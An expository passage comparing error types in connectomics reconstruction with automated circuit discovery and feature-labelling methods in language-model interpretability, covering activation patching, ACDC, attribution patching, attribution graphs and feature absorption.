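Such a detector can still help choose which sites people review. If 1 percent of 100,000 sites had errors, reviewers would check 9,820 sites instead of all of them and find 910 of the 1,000 errors. At one and a half minutes per site, about as long as a first decision took in NeuVue, this would take about 250 hours instead of 2,500. But if software acted on every alarm without review, it would make nearly ten wrong cuts for each right one. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.9 percent for 90 percent of its alarms to be real at this error rate.

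Benchmarks usually contain a much higher proportion of errors than a real volume does, because their makers need enough examples of each kind. An early release of ConnectomeBench2 had 77,213 sites where experts had corrected a merge error and 38,272 control sites for the same task, according to the dataset card from Brown and colleagues. About two thirds of the sites therefore contained an error.

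This mix also affects calibration. If a model is calibrated on data where two thirds of the sites contain an error, a score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. The odds were already 2 to 1 without the images, so the images raised them by a factor of 4.5. Where only 1 percent of sites contain an error, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 4.5 to 99, a probability of about 4 percent. A lab has to correct for this difference before using the scores to set a cutoff.

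AutoProof had an easier starting point in focused merging because the agglomeration scores had already selected likely candidates, so 20 percent of the candidate joins were right. It wrongly proposed 400 of the 16,000 false candidates, a specificity of 97.5 percent. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 1 percent, only about 27 percent of its proposals would be correct. Neighboring pieces that no software has preselected are much less likely to belong together. In the examples that Jiang and colleagues used to train other models for comparison with Probe-EM, only 433 of 9,132 pairs belonged together.

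Proofreaders judged the edits that NEURD's rules proposed in real data, so the agreement rates of 95 and 99 percent already reflect how rare errors are. Those rates can be compared with AutoProof's precision, but not with a balanced accuracy from a benchmark.

### Finding a merge error and cutting it

A detector that correctly flags a split error also identifies which segments to join, but after it flags a merge error, someone still has to choose among many possible cuts.

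Ko, Jeong and Wang (2026) note in *ContactCut* that software has reached human-level accuracy at identifying merge errors but not at correcting them. Their program lists every contact between supervoxels within 500 nanometers of a known error location. For each contact, it calculates the minimum cut that would separate the two supervoxels. It then ranks the cuts, giving higher rank to those that pass through a narrow connection and separate more than a tiny fragment.

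ContactCut was the most accurate automatic method in the comparison, yet it placed at least 90 percent of the object's volume on the correct side in only 42 percent of the mouse corrections and 43 percent of the fly corrections. The comparison treated the cuts that proofreaders had made as correct, though these may not be perfect. A version trained on mouse data did almost exactly as well on flies as one trained on fly data. This may be because ContactCut doesn't use the microscope images when it ranks cuts.

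A good cut was often among the candidates, but ContactCut didn't choose it. Ko and colleagues scored each cut by how much its two sides overlapped with the recorded ones, with 1 as a perfect match. On the mouse data, ContactCut's choices averaged 0.66, while the best available candidates averaged 0.84. A second version of the program therefore offers a basic cut and five alternatives for a person to choose from. The best of these six averaged 0.83 on the same data, but the researchers haven't yet tested how often proofreaders would pick it or how much time this would save them.

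## How automated circuit discovery works, and which steps people still do

Interpretability software has to narrow a very large number of possible connections to a set small enough for a person to examine. Researchers can change any part of a model and run it again, so most automated circuit discovery methods either test thousands of connections this way or estimate what those tests would show.

### Activation patching

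Activation patching measures how much one component of a model matters for a behavior. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have different right answers. A much-studied task called indirect object identification supplies pairs like this:

- **Clean prompt:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (the right next word is Mary).
- **Corrupted prompt:** the same sentence, except that Mary gives the apple (the right next word is John).

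A researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the clean prompt again but replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from the corrupted prompt. All later components recompute their outputs from the changed value. If the answer shifts toward John, the head carried information the model used to choose between the names.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose Mary's logit is 3 higher than John's on the clean prompt and 3 lower on the corrupted one. If patching one head reduces the difference from 3 to 1, that head has an effect of 2, a third of the 6-point gap between the two prompts. Researchers average this effect over many prompt pairs.

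Some researchers overwrite a component's value with zeros. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead use values from a second prompt in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, so that each component only takes values it would really produce. They also point out that the second prompt largely defines the task. If it replaced a name with a random one, the test would identify the components that distinguish the right name from a random name, and these may differ from the components identified with another second prompt.

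Researchers can also patch in reverse, by running the corrupted prompt and restoring one component's clean value. This tests how far restoring that component alone is enough to recover the right answer, whereas putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the model needs the component.

A component can look unimportant if the model has a backup for it. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model often used for such tests, some "primary" heads move the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when researchers patch the primary ones. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the primary heads and 0.74 for the backups. They then averaged over many experiments that patched heads in groups and held some later heads at their normal values so that these could not compensate. With this method, the measured effect was 1.16 for the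 primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

### ACDC removes connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. These researchers chose a behavior, prompts that produce it, and a way to measure it. They decided how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or single neurons. Then they patched one part after another to remove everything the behavior didn't need. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching, with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

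ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. It starts at the output and works backward:

1. It takes a component and replaces what one earlier component sends to it with the value from the corrupted prompt.
2. It runs the model and compares the predictions with those of the full model.
3. If the predictions have barely changed, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it keeps it.
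4. It repeats this for every connection into the component, then moves to the next component.

The rule for removing a connection is

D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

G is the full model, H is the current circuit, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's. The researcher sets the threshold τ. A higher threshold removes more connections, leaving a smaller but less accurate circuit.

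In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But ACDC's results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and settings, and it tended to miss components that work against the right answer.

ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for every connection. Testing 32,000 connections on 100 prompt pairs takes 3.2 million runs for one behavior in a very small model.

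### Attribution patching estimates every patch at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the measured result L changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model produces the gradients for all activations together. If a connection carries the value **e** in the clean run and **e′** in the corrupted run, the estimated effect of patching it is

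ΔL ≈ (**e′** − **e**) · ∂L/∂**e**

Suppose a connection carries a single number, 2 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is −0.5. The estimate is (5 − 2) × (−0.5) = −1.5, so patching this connection should lower the logit difference by about 1.5. The researcher ranks all the connections by the size of this estimate and keeps the top ones.

| Method | How it measures a connection | Model runs per prompt pair for 32,000 connections |
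|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Exactly, one at a time | About 32,000 |
| ACDC | Exactly, with earlier removals left in place | Up to about 32,000 |
| Attribution patching | From one gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | From the average of several gradients, usually 5 | About 5 forward, 5 backward |

ACDC tests each connection once, so the compute it needs grows with the number of connections. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth when they write that it is exponential in the number of components, but ACDC still needs much more compute than their method, attribution patching.

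Attribution patching gives rough estimates. On a small model, Syed and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Attribution patching still matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend running it first and then using ACDC on the connections that remain.

The error comes from treating a curve as a straight line. Suppose that moving an activation a fraction λ of the way to its corrupted value changes the result by 2λ − λ². The full patch (λ = 1) changes it by 1, but the slope at the start predicts a change of 2. Integrated gradients average the slope at several points along the way. Using λ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives an estimate of 1.2.

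Researchers still commonly use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to open models with up to 4 billion parameters. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) preferred ACDC. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent. This gap is much larger than the benchmark results suggest, so researchers can't assume that EAP-IG, the faster method, will work on a new model and task.

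### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They judged the circuit by three criteria that researchers still use.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behavior when everything outside it is patched. A common formula is

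faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. In the example above, m(N) is 3 and m(∅) is −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 3)/6, or 90 percent. The animacy study kept the smallest circuit that reached 85 percent.

A circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the behavior. Researchers test this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether both change in the same way. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components, meaning that removing each one matters in at least one situation.

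Two heads, A and B, that can each do the same job show why all three criteria are needed. A circuit with only A is faithful but incomplete, because removing A breaks the circuit while the full model still works using B. Adding B makes the circuit complete, and B passes the test for minimality because removing it changes the circuit's performance once A is gone.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to test because the number of subsets doubles with each added component. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

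### The newest benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare discovery methods across several tasks and models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. Each method ranks the connections. The benchmark then measures faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from the top 0.1 percent of connections to all of them, and combines the results into two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

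CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the share of connections in the circuit. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do well on the task, and CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how much a circuit's behavior differs from the full model's. If the circuits matched the full model perfectly at every size, CPR would be about 1 and CMD would be 0.

In the first results, from 2025, EAP-IG did best overall. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models and sometimes did surprisingly badly. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it only 28 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the best gradient method. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because exact patching tests each connection alone and was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples.

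An open competition later that year brought further gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team raised CPR on GPT-2 Small's name task from 1.85 to 2.43 by averaging the scores from four methods. Another team removed connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others.

Matryoshka Attribution was the leader in September 2026, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for every component (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka attribution*). At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, keeps the components with the highest scores and moves the others toward their corrupted values. It then adjusts the scores to restore the original answer. Because the circuit size keeps changing, the method learns a single ranking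 that works for small and large circuits.

A circuit that matched the model perfectly would have a CPR of about 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain nearly all of the model's components.

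Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, in October 2026. JuntaLearner patches groups of components together, moving from large groups to smaller ones, so it can detect components that matter only in combination. The researchers added up 1 − CMD over the benchmark's 12 model-task pairs, so a perfect method would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0, but Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, so which method looks better depends on the metric.

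JuntaLearner's main advantage over exact patching is speed on larger models. In a separate set of 15 tests on attention heads, it scored almost the same as exact patching on every measure with its default settings. On the slowest task with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits and found that even when both were the same size and came from the same method, the worse one scored higher on faithfulness in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method. On small models with known circuits, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed connections made up 72 to 81 percent of the errors of three fast methods.

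Software now handles both the search and much of the scoring. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) checks a circuit in six ways, including whether the search gives the same result on different samples of data and whether the circuit still works when the corrupted prompts change. But a person still has to define the behavior, and the software can't check whether that definition makes sense. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran a search algorithm on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an even mix of arithmetic and name prompts. The algorithm returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 92 percent on arithmetic and 84 percent on names. But the circuit found for arithmetic alone scored 4 percent on names, so the two tasks apparently rely on different parts of the model. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could have mistaken it for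 a single mechanism.

### Attribution graphs

These methods find which components matter across many prompts, but a single component, such as an attention head or MLP layer, can do many unrelated things. Attribution graphs use features instead of components, and each graph explains one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's team makes them.

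| Step | Result | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a transcoder | A dictionary of features for the whole model | Software, once per model |
| Choose a prompt and an output | The behavior to explain | A person |
| Build a replacement model and calculate attributions | A graph with up to millions of connections | Software |
| Prune the graph | Tens or hundreds of features | Software, with a cutoff that people set |
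| Label the features | A short description of each | A person, sometimes starting from an automatic label |
| Group the features | A simple diagram | A person |
| Test by intervention | Evidence for or against the diagram | A person plans the test and software runs it |

Researchers build a replacement model by swapping the original model's MLP layers for a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the software adds the difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLP output back in as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. It also fixes the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement's outputs then match the original's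 exactly on that prompt, though it may still compute them differently.

**Linear attribution.** With these parts fixed, the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight between the two features on this prompt. The input to a feature is the sum of these contributions. In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with DAG. Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the letter D. It contributes 2. If other features contribute 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, then "Digital" supplies half of the total input of 4.

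The software prunes the graph by adding up each node's influence on the output along every path and removing the weakest nodes. A completeness score measures the fraction of the remaining nodes' input that comes from parts of the graph that people can see, rather than from error nodes and pruned features. (This differs from the circuit completeness described above.) Pruning more nodes makes the graph quicker to read, but the graph then explains less. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default cutoff left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter cutoff left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

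People still label features by looking at the texts that activate each one and the words it promotes. Features that respond to or promote a particular word are easy to label, while those in the middle layers take more work. People then combine features that play the same role into a supernode. For example, three features in the acronym graph respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered all the groupings they needed.

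The team tests the finished diagram by intervening on the original model. They reverse the activations of one supernode and measure how the others change. When they did this to "Digital" or to "Analytics", the features that promote the letters DA became weaker, as the graph predicted. More generally, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off.

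Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit the results. But they usually tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect, which made the diagram more likely to pass. They also kept attention patterns fixed during the tests, so effects that depend on a change in attention would not appear.

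### Hours of work and share of successes

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one of these circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even when the prompt had only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and it depends on their own judgment of what counts as insight. The method often fails when the important step is determining where the model attends, because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed.

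If analyzing a prompt takes three hours whether or not it succeeds, and about a quarter of attempts succeed, each successful explanation takes about 12 hours of work. A study of 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, or 1.5 person-years at 2,000 hours a year, and would explain about 250 of them. The total time may be lower, since an experienced analyst can probably abandon some failures early.

Proofreading a fly neuron took under half an hour on average, and other scientists can use the corrected neuron in any later study. With attribution graphs, researchers can reuse the transcoder and the feature labels, but they have to trace and group the features again for each new prompt.

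### Automatic feature labels

When ACDC appeared in 2023, Conmy and colleagues knew of little other work on automating interpretability apart from a project by Bills and colleagues, who had language models label the neurons of other language models. Researchers now do the same for features, usually in three steps:

1. Software runs many texts through the model under study and collects passages that activate the feature.
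2. A second language model reads these passages, with the activations marked, and writes a short description.
3. A language model that has only the description reads new passages and predicts where the feature will be active.

The label's score is how well the predictions **p** match the real activations **a**, often measured by their correlation:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

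Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4 on five words. The third word is "digital" and the fifth is "online". If the description mentions only "digital", the predictions might be 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predictions and the activations is 0.875, although the description misses one of the two words that activate the feature.

In a simpler test, the model uses the description to pick which of several passages activate the feature. The result depends on the other passages in the test. For example, "words about technology" is too broad a description for a feature that responds only to "digital". It will still do well if the other passages are about cooking and sport, but badly if they are about software.

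Both tests measure when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. From example texts alone, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature was for any sum that ends in 5. When they plotted its activity over all two-digit additions, they saw that it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and used automatic scores mainly to compare whole dictionaries.

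The cost per feature depends on how much text the models read and the price of running them. If they read and write 8,000 tokens to label and score one feature, at $0.50 per million tokens, each feature costs 0.4 cents, or $120,000 for the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A stronger model at $5 per million tokens would cost $1.2 million. Either is far cheaper than having people spend a minute on each feature, so a lab can afford to label them all.

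### Automatic grouping

Later tools also automate the grouping that Ameisen and colleagues did by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) records how each feature responds to a set of test prompts, then assigns it one of four roles using fixed rules that people can read, as they can with NEURD. Features with the same role and name become one supernode.

*ADAG* (2026) groups features into supernodes by what they do in the graph. It compares which inputs activate two features and which outputs they promote, and gives the pair a high similarity only if both match. The similarity is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an input score of 0.9 and an output score of 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This helps keep features with opposite effects out of the same supernode.

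*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to write the labels and group the features. The paper calls its grouping naive because it ignores where features sit in the model and how they influence each other. Human analysts use both kinds of information, and they often trace the graph backward from the output.

Automatic annotation can also help people choose which prompts to study. When every graph takes hours to read, an analyst has to pick prompts that seem promising. If software can annotate thousands of graphs, it can search them for anything unusual and give the analyst a short list. One graph from such a search had active supernodes about rivers, although the prompt didn't mention water.

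## How errors in automated interpretability compare with reconstruction errors

A lab can label every feature automatically but can't have a person check each label, so the kinds of mistakes the software makes matter. Most reconstruction errors in connectomics have a rough counterpart in feature dictionaries and attribution graphs. Some are easier to repair than the originals, and others are much harder to notice.

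### Mixed features and narrow labels

The counterpart of a merge error is a feature or artificial neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such mixtures may be rare in current language models. In Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B, about 7 percent of units had two related functions, and the auditors did not yet understand another 2 to 4 percent. Even if all the units they did not understand mix unrelated concepts, the rate is at most about 4 percent by the auditors' standards.

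A label can cause the same confusion when it describes only a feature's strongest activations. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and for steam engines. An analyst who sees the label "Titanic" in a graph for a text about locomotives may wrongly conclude that the model has connected locomotives with the ship. A label can also omit what a neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap note that the automatic description of their "John" neuron covers when the neuron is active but doesn't mention John.

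A lab can look for narrow labels by scoring them on texts from a feature's whole range of activity. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model only a neuron's description, and it predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was easy because the non-activating passages were random texts. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron damages the model, and the simulations undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. Their descriptions fit weak activations less well, but the model also depends less on those, so a narrow label may often do little harm.

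### One concept in many features

Just as segmentation can split a neuron, a dictionary can divide one concept among several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. The features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

*Tree SAE* (2026) uses a common test for splitting, based on the first letters of words. Researchers pick the feature that best detects words beginning with a certain letter, then check whether adding more features improves detection. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, the letter counts as split. Suppose one feature detects 60 of 100 words that begin with S, with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.75. If a second feature detects another 25, also with no false alarms, the score rises to 0.92, so S counts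 as split.

A dictionary can also split a concept across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. Their cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the simpler graph doesn't show something the separate transcoders had revealed, which is that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer transcoder has removed a split but merged distinct steps.

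### Feature absorption

Absorption happens when one concept always implies another. For example, the word "short" always begins with S. A dictionary may have one feature for "begins with S" and another for "short", but the first can fail to activate on "short" because the second already encodes the fact that the word begins with S. The S feature then means "begins with S, except for 'short'".

Training rewards this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a proof by Chanin and colleagues for two features with activations of 1. Let p₁ be the probability that only the broad concept is present, p₂ the probability that both are, and δ the fraction of the broad feature's activity that the narrow feature takes over. The average sparsity penalty, which training tries to reduce, is

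penalty = p₁ + p₂·(2 − δ)

In a sample of 100 words that begin with S, of which ten are "short", the total penalty is 90 + 10 × 2 = 110 without absorption and 90 + 10 × 1 = 100 with full absorption. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, because with absorption the direction for "short" also encodes that the word begins with S. Gaps in a dictionary's broad features can therefore lower its penalty.

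*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the replacement of a broad feature by narrow ones that together cover about the same cases, and absorption as a failure of the broad feature, which remains, on part of its own concept. In a brain map, absorption would be like cutting a branch off one neuron and attaching it to another, which is both a split error and a merge error. An analyst who reads the texts that activate the feature for words beginning with S will find nothing wrong, because every one of those texts contains such a word.

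To detect absorption, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier, to recognize words' first letters from the model's activations. They then count how often the features chosen for a letter miss a word that begins with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 35 percent, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption is not necessarily worst for rare concepts. *C²R* (2026), which tests a training method meant to reduce absorption, reports rates below 10 percent for Q, J and X, no higher than for common letters such as C and S.

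The test works because anyone can check how a word is spelled. Concepts such as deception have no comparable set of correct answers, so a feature labeled "deception" could have gaps that nobody knows about.

### Influences that the graph leaves out

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they miss real influences, much as a detector misses synapses. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, attention heads pick out "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt", which matches the current word.

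The gap matters more when the answer is harder to guess. When the model chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of World War II, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but not how it knew that 1945 was right. The researchers found three features by hand that seem to mark a correct answer, and interventions confirmed that these features matter.

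The missing influences are hard to add because attention depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions. With 100 active features per position, each pair of positions has 10,000 feature pairs per attention head. An analysis may also have to cover many heads. In one GPT-2 example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), it took more than 40 heads to account for 80 percent of the influence that passed through attention.

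In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and add the result to attribution graphs. Half a year later, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Their method breaks the comparison between two positions into a few components that people can interpret.

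Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. An analyst can use similar pairs to check whether a graph omits the effects of attention. If changing the first "Aunt" to "Cousin" makes "Sally" less likely, but the graph shows no route from "Aunt" to the answer, the graph is missing an influence.

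Interpretability researchers have no recall figure for influences comparable to the 81 percent for synapses in the male fly. The nearest substitute is a comparison between the original model and the replacement model used to build the graph. Ameisen and colleagues changed the same features in both models and measured the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These discrepancies reflect everything that makes the two models respond differently, not only missing influences.

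### Activity the dictionary cannot reconstruct

The error nodes in an attribution graph resemble orphan fragments because they represent real activity that affects the output but doesn't belong to any known feature. Software can calculate their size exactly on any prompt because it has the original activations to compare with. In the largest dictionary for Anthropic's 18-layer model, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 21.7 percent, even with 30 million features.

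Modest errors in each layer can add up to a large gap in the explanation. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that people can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error node. In one representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 80 percent of the input to the important nodes came from features, but the replacement score was only 0.61, with the other 39 percent of the influence beginning at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score was 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) also uses this score to compare transcoders.

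The replacement score depends partly on how many features are active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score because it used 452 features per token, while its two main competitors used 360. A fair comparison of dictionaries therefore has to hold the number of active features fixed.

Most orphan fragments in a fly brain are small twigs, and a proofreader can often follow one to its neuron. An error node has no inputs to follow, so only a better dictionary can fix it. Error nodes can also dominate a graph where an explanation is most needed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace how the model had recognized the request, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

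### Which errors cost most

In connectomics, merge errors take the most work to repair. In an attribution graph, an analyst can easily remove a wrongly grouped feature from its group, since the group is only an annotation. But the analyst can't split a single feature that mixes several concepts, so the lab has to train another dictionary or use other units.

Missing influences and unexplained activity probably take more analyst time than absorbed features or narrow labels. Analysts spend an estimated 12 hours per successful explanation, nine of them on prompts that fail. Nobody has published a breakdown of these failures by cause, but attention is a frequent one. When the gap is obvious, the analyst loses a few hours, but an absorbed feature or a narrow label may never be noticed and can lead the analyst to a confident but wrong explanation.

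One reason to prefer over-splitting is that people can group narrow features later but can't separate a mixed one. Connectomics labs start with small pieces of neuron for the same reason. But a small piece of neuron contains no more foreign material than a large one, whereas larger, sparser dictionaries have more absorption. Grouping the fragments of a concept repairs a split but not an absorption, because adding the "short" feature to the S group also brings in everything else that "short" means. A smaller dictionary would avoid some absorption but would leave more activity unexplained. A lab that prefers narrow features therefore needs to test for absorption as well.

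Narrow features also multiply the review work. If a circuit connects three concepts in a row and each concept splits into ten features, the graph has 30 features and up to 200 connections instead of two. Software can do much of the work of grouping these features by concept, but another prompt may activate different features from each group, so a circuit that people have checked on one prompt may not hold on the next.

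### No membrane around a feature

Proofreaders who disagree about whether to join two segments can check the images for a membrane, but analysts who disagree about whether "during" is one concept or several have no comparable evidence to check. *A Path Already Walked*, a workshop paper on borrowing methods from brain research, cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can find different features in different training runs and may not identify a unique set of basic units. Without a correct set of features to compare against, researchers cannot calculate an error rate for a feature dictionary as connectomics labs do for a segmentation.

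A plausible explanation is not enough evidence that a feature is real. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

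A lab can therefore check its labels by running the same software on an untrained copy of the model. If the labels score nearly as well there, the scores are weak evidence of what the trained model has learned. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against.

### Are neurons already usable units?

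Studying artificial neurons directly would remove part of this problem, because two labs that study the same model have the same neurons and no second network introduces reconstruction errors. Cammarata argues that researchers abandoned neurons because they misread the early evidence. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

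Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to related patterns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture.

Shone and Dunlap answered two further objections to using neurons to interpret models. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, although earlier work suggested that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be split among many neurons and still be readable. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for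 Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Direct comparisons of transcoders and neurons have produced conflicting results. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on every measure they used. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively neurons. It also found that replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than replacing them with a reduced set of neurons, even though the reconstruction error was similar. The two studies used different models, so neither result is conclusive.

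Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated the measurement on 23 open models from several families. It counted how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
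| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

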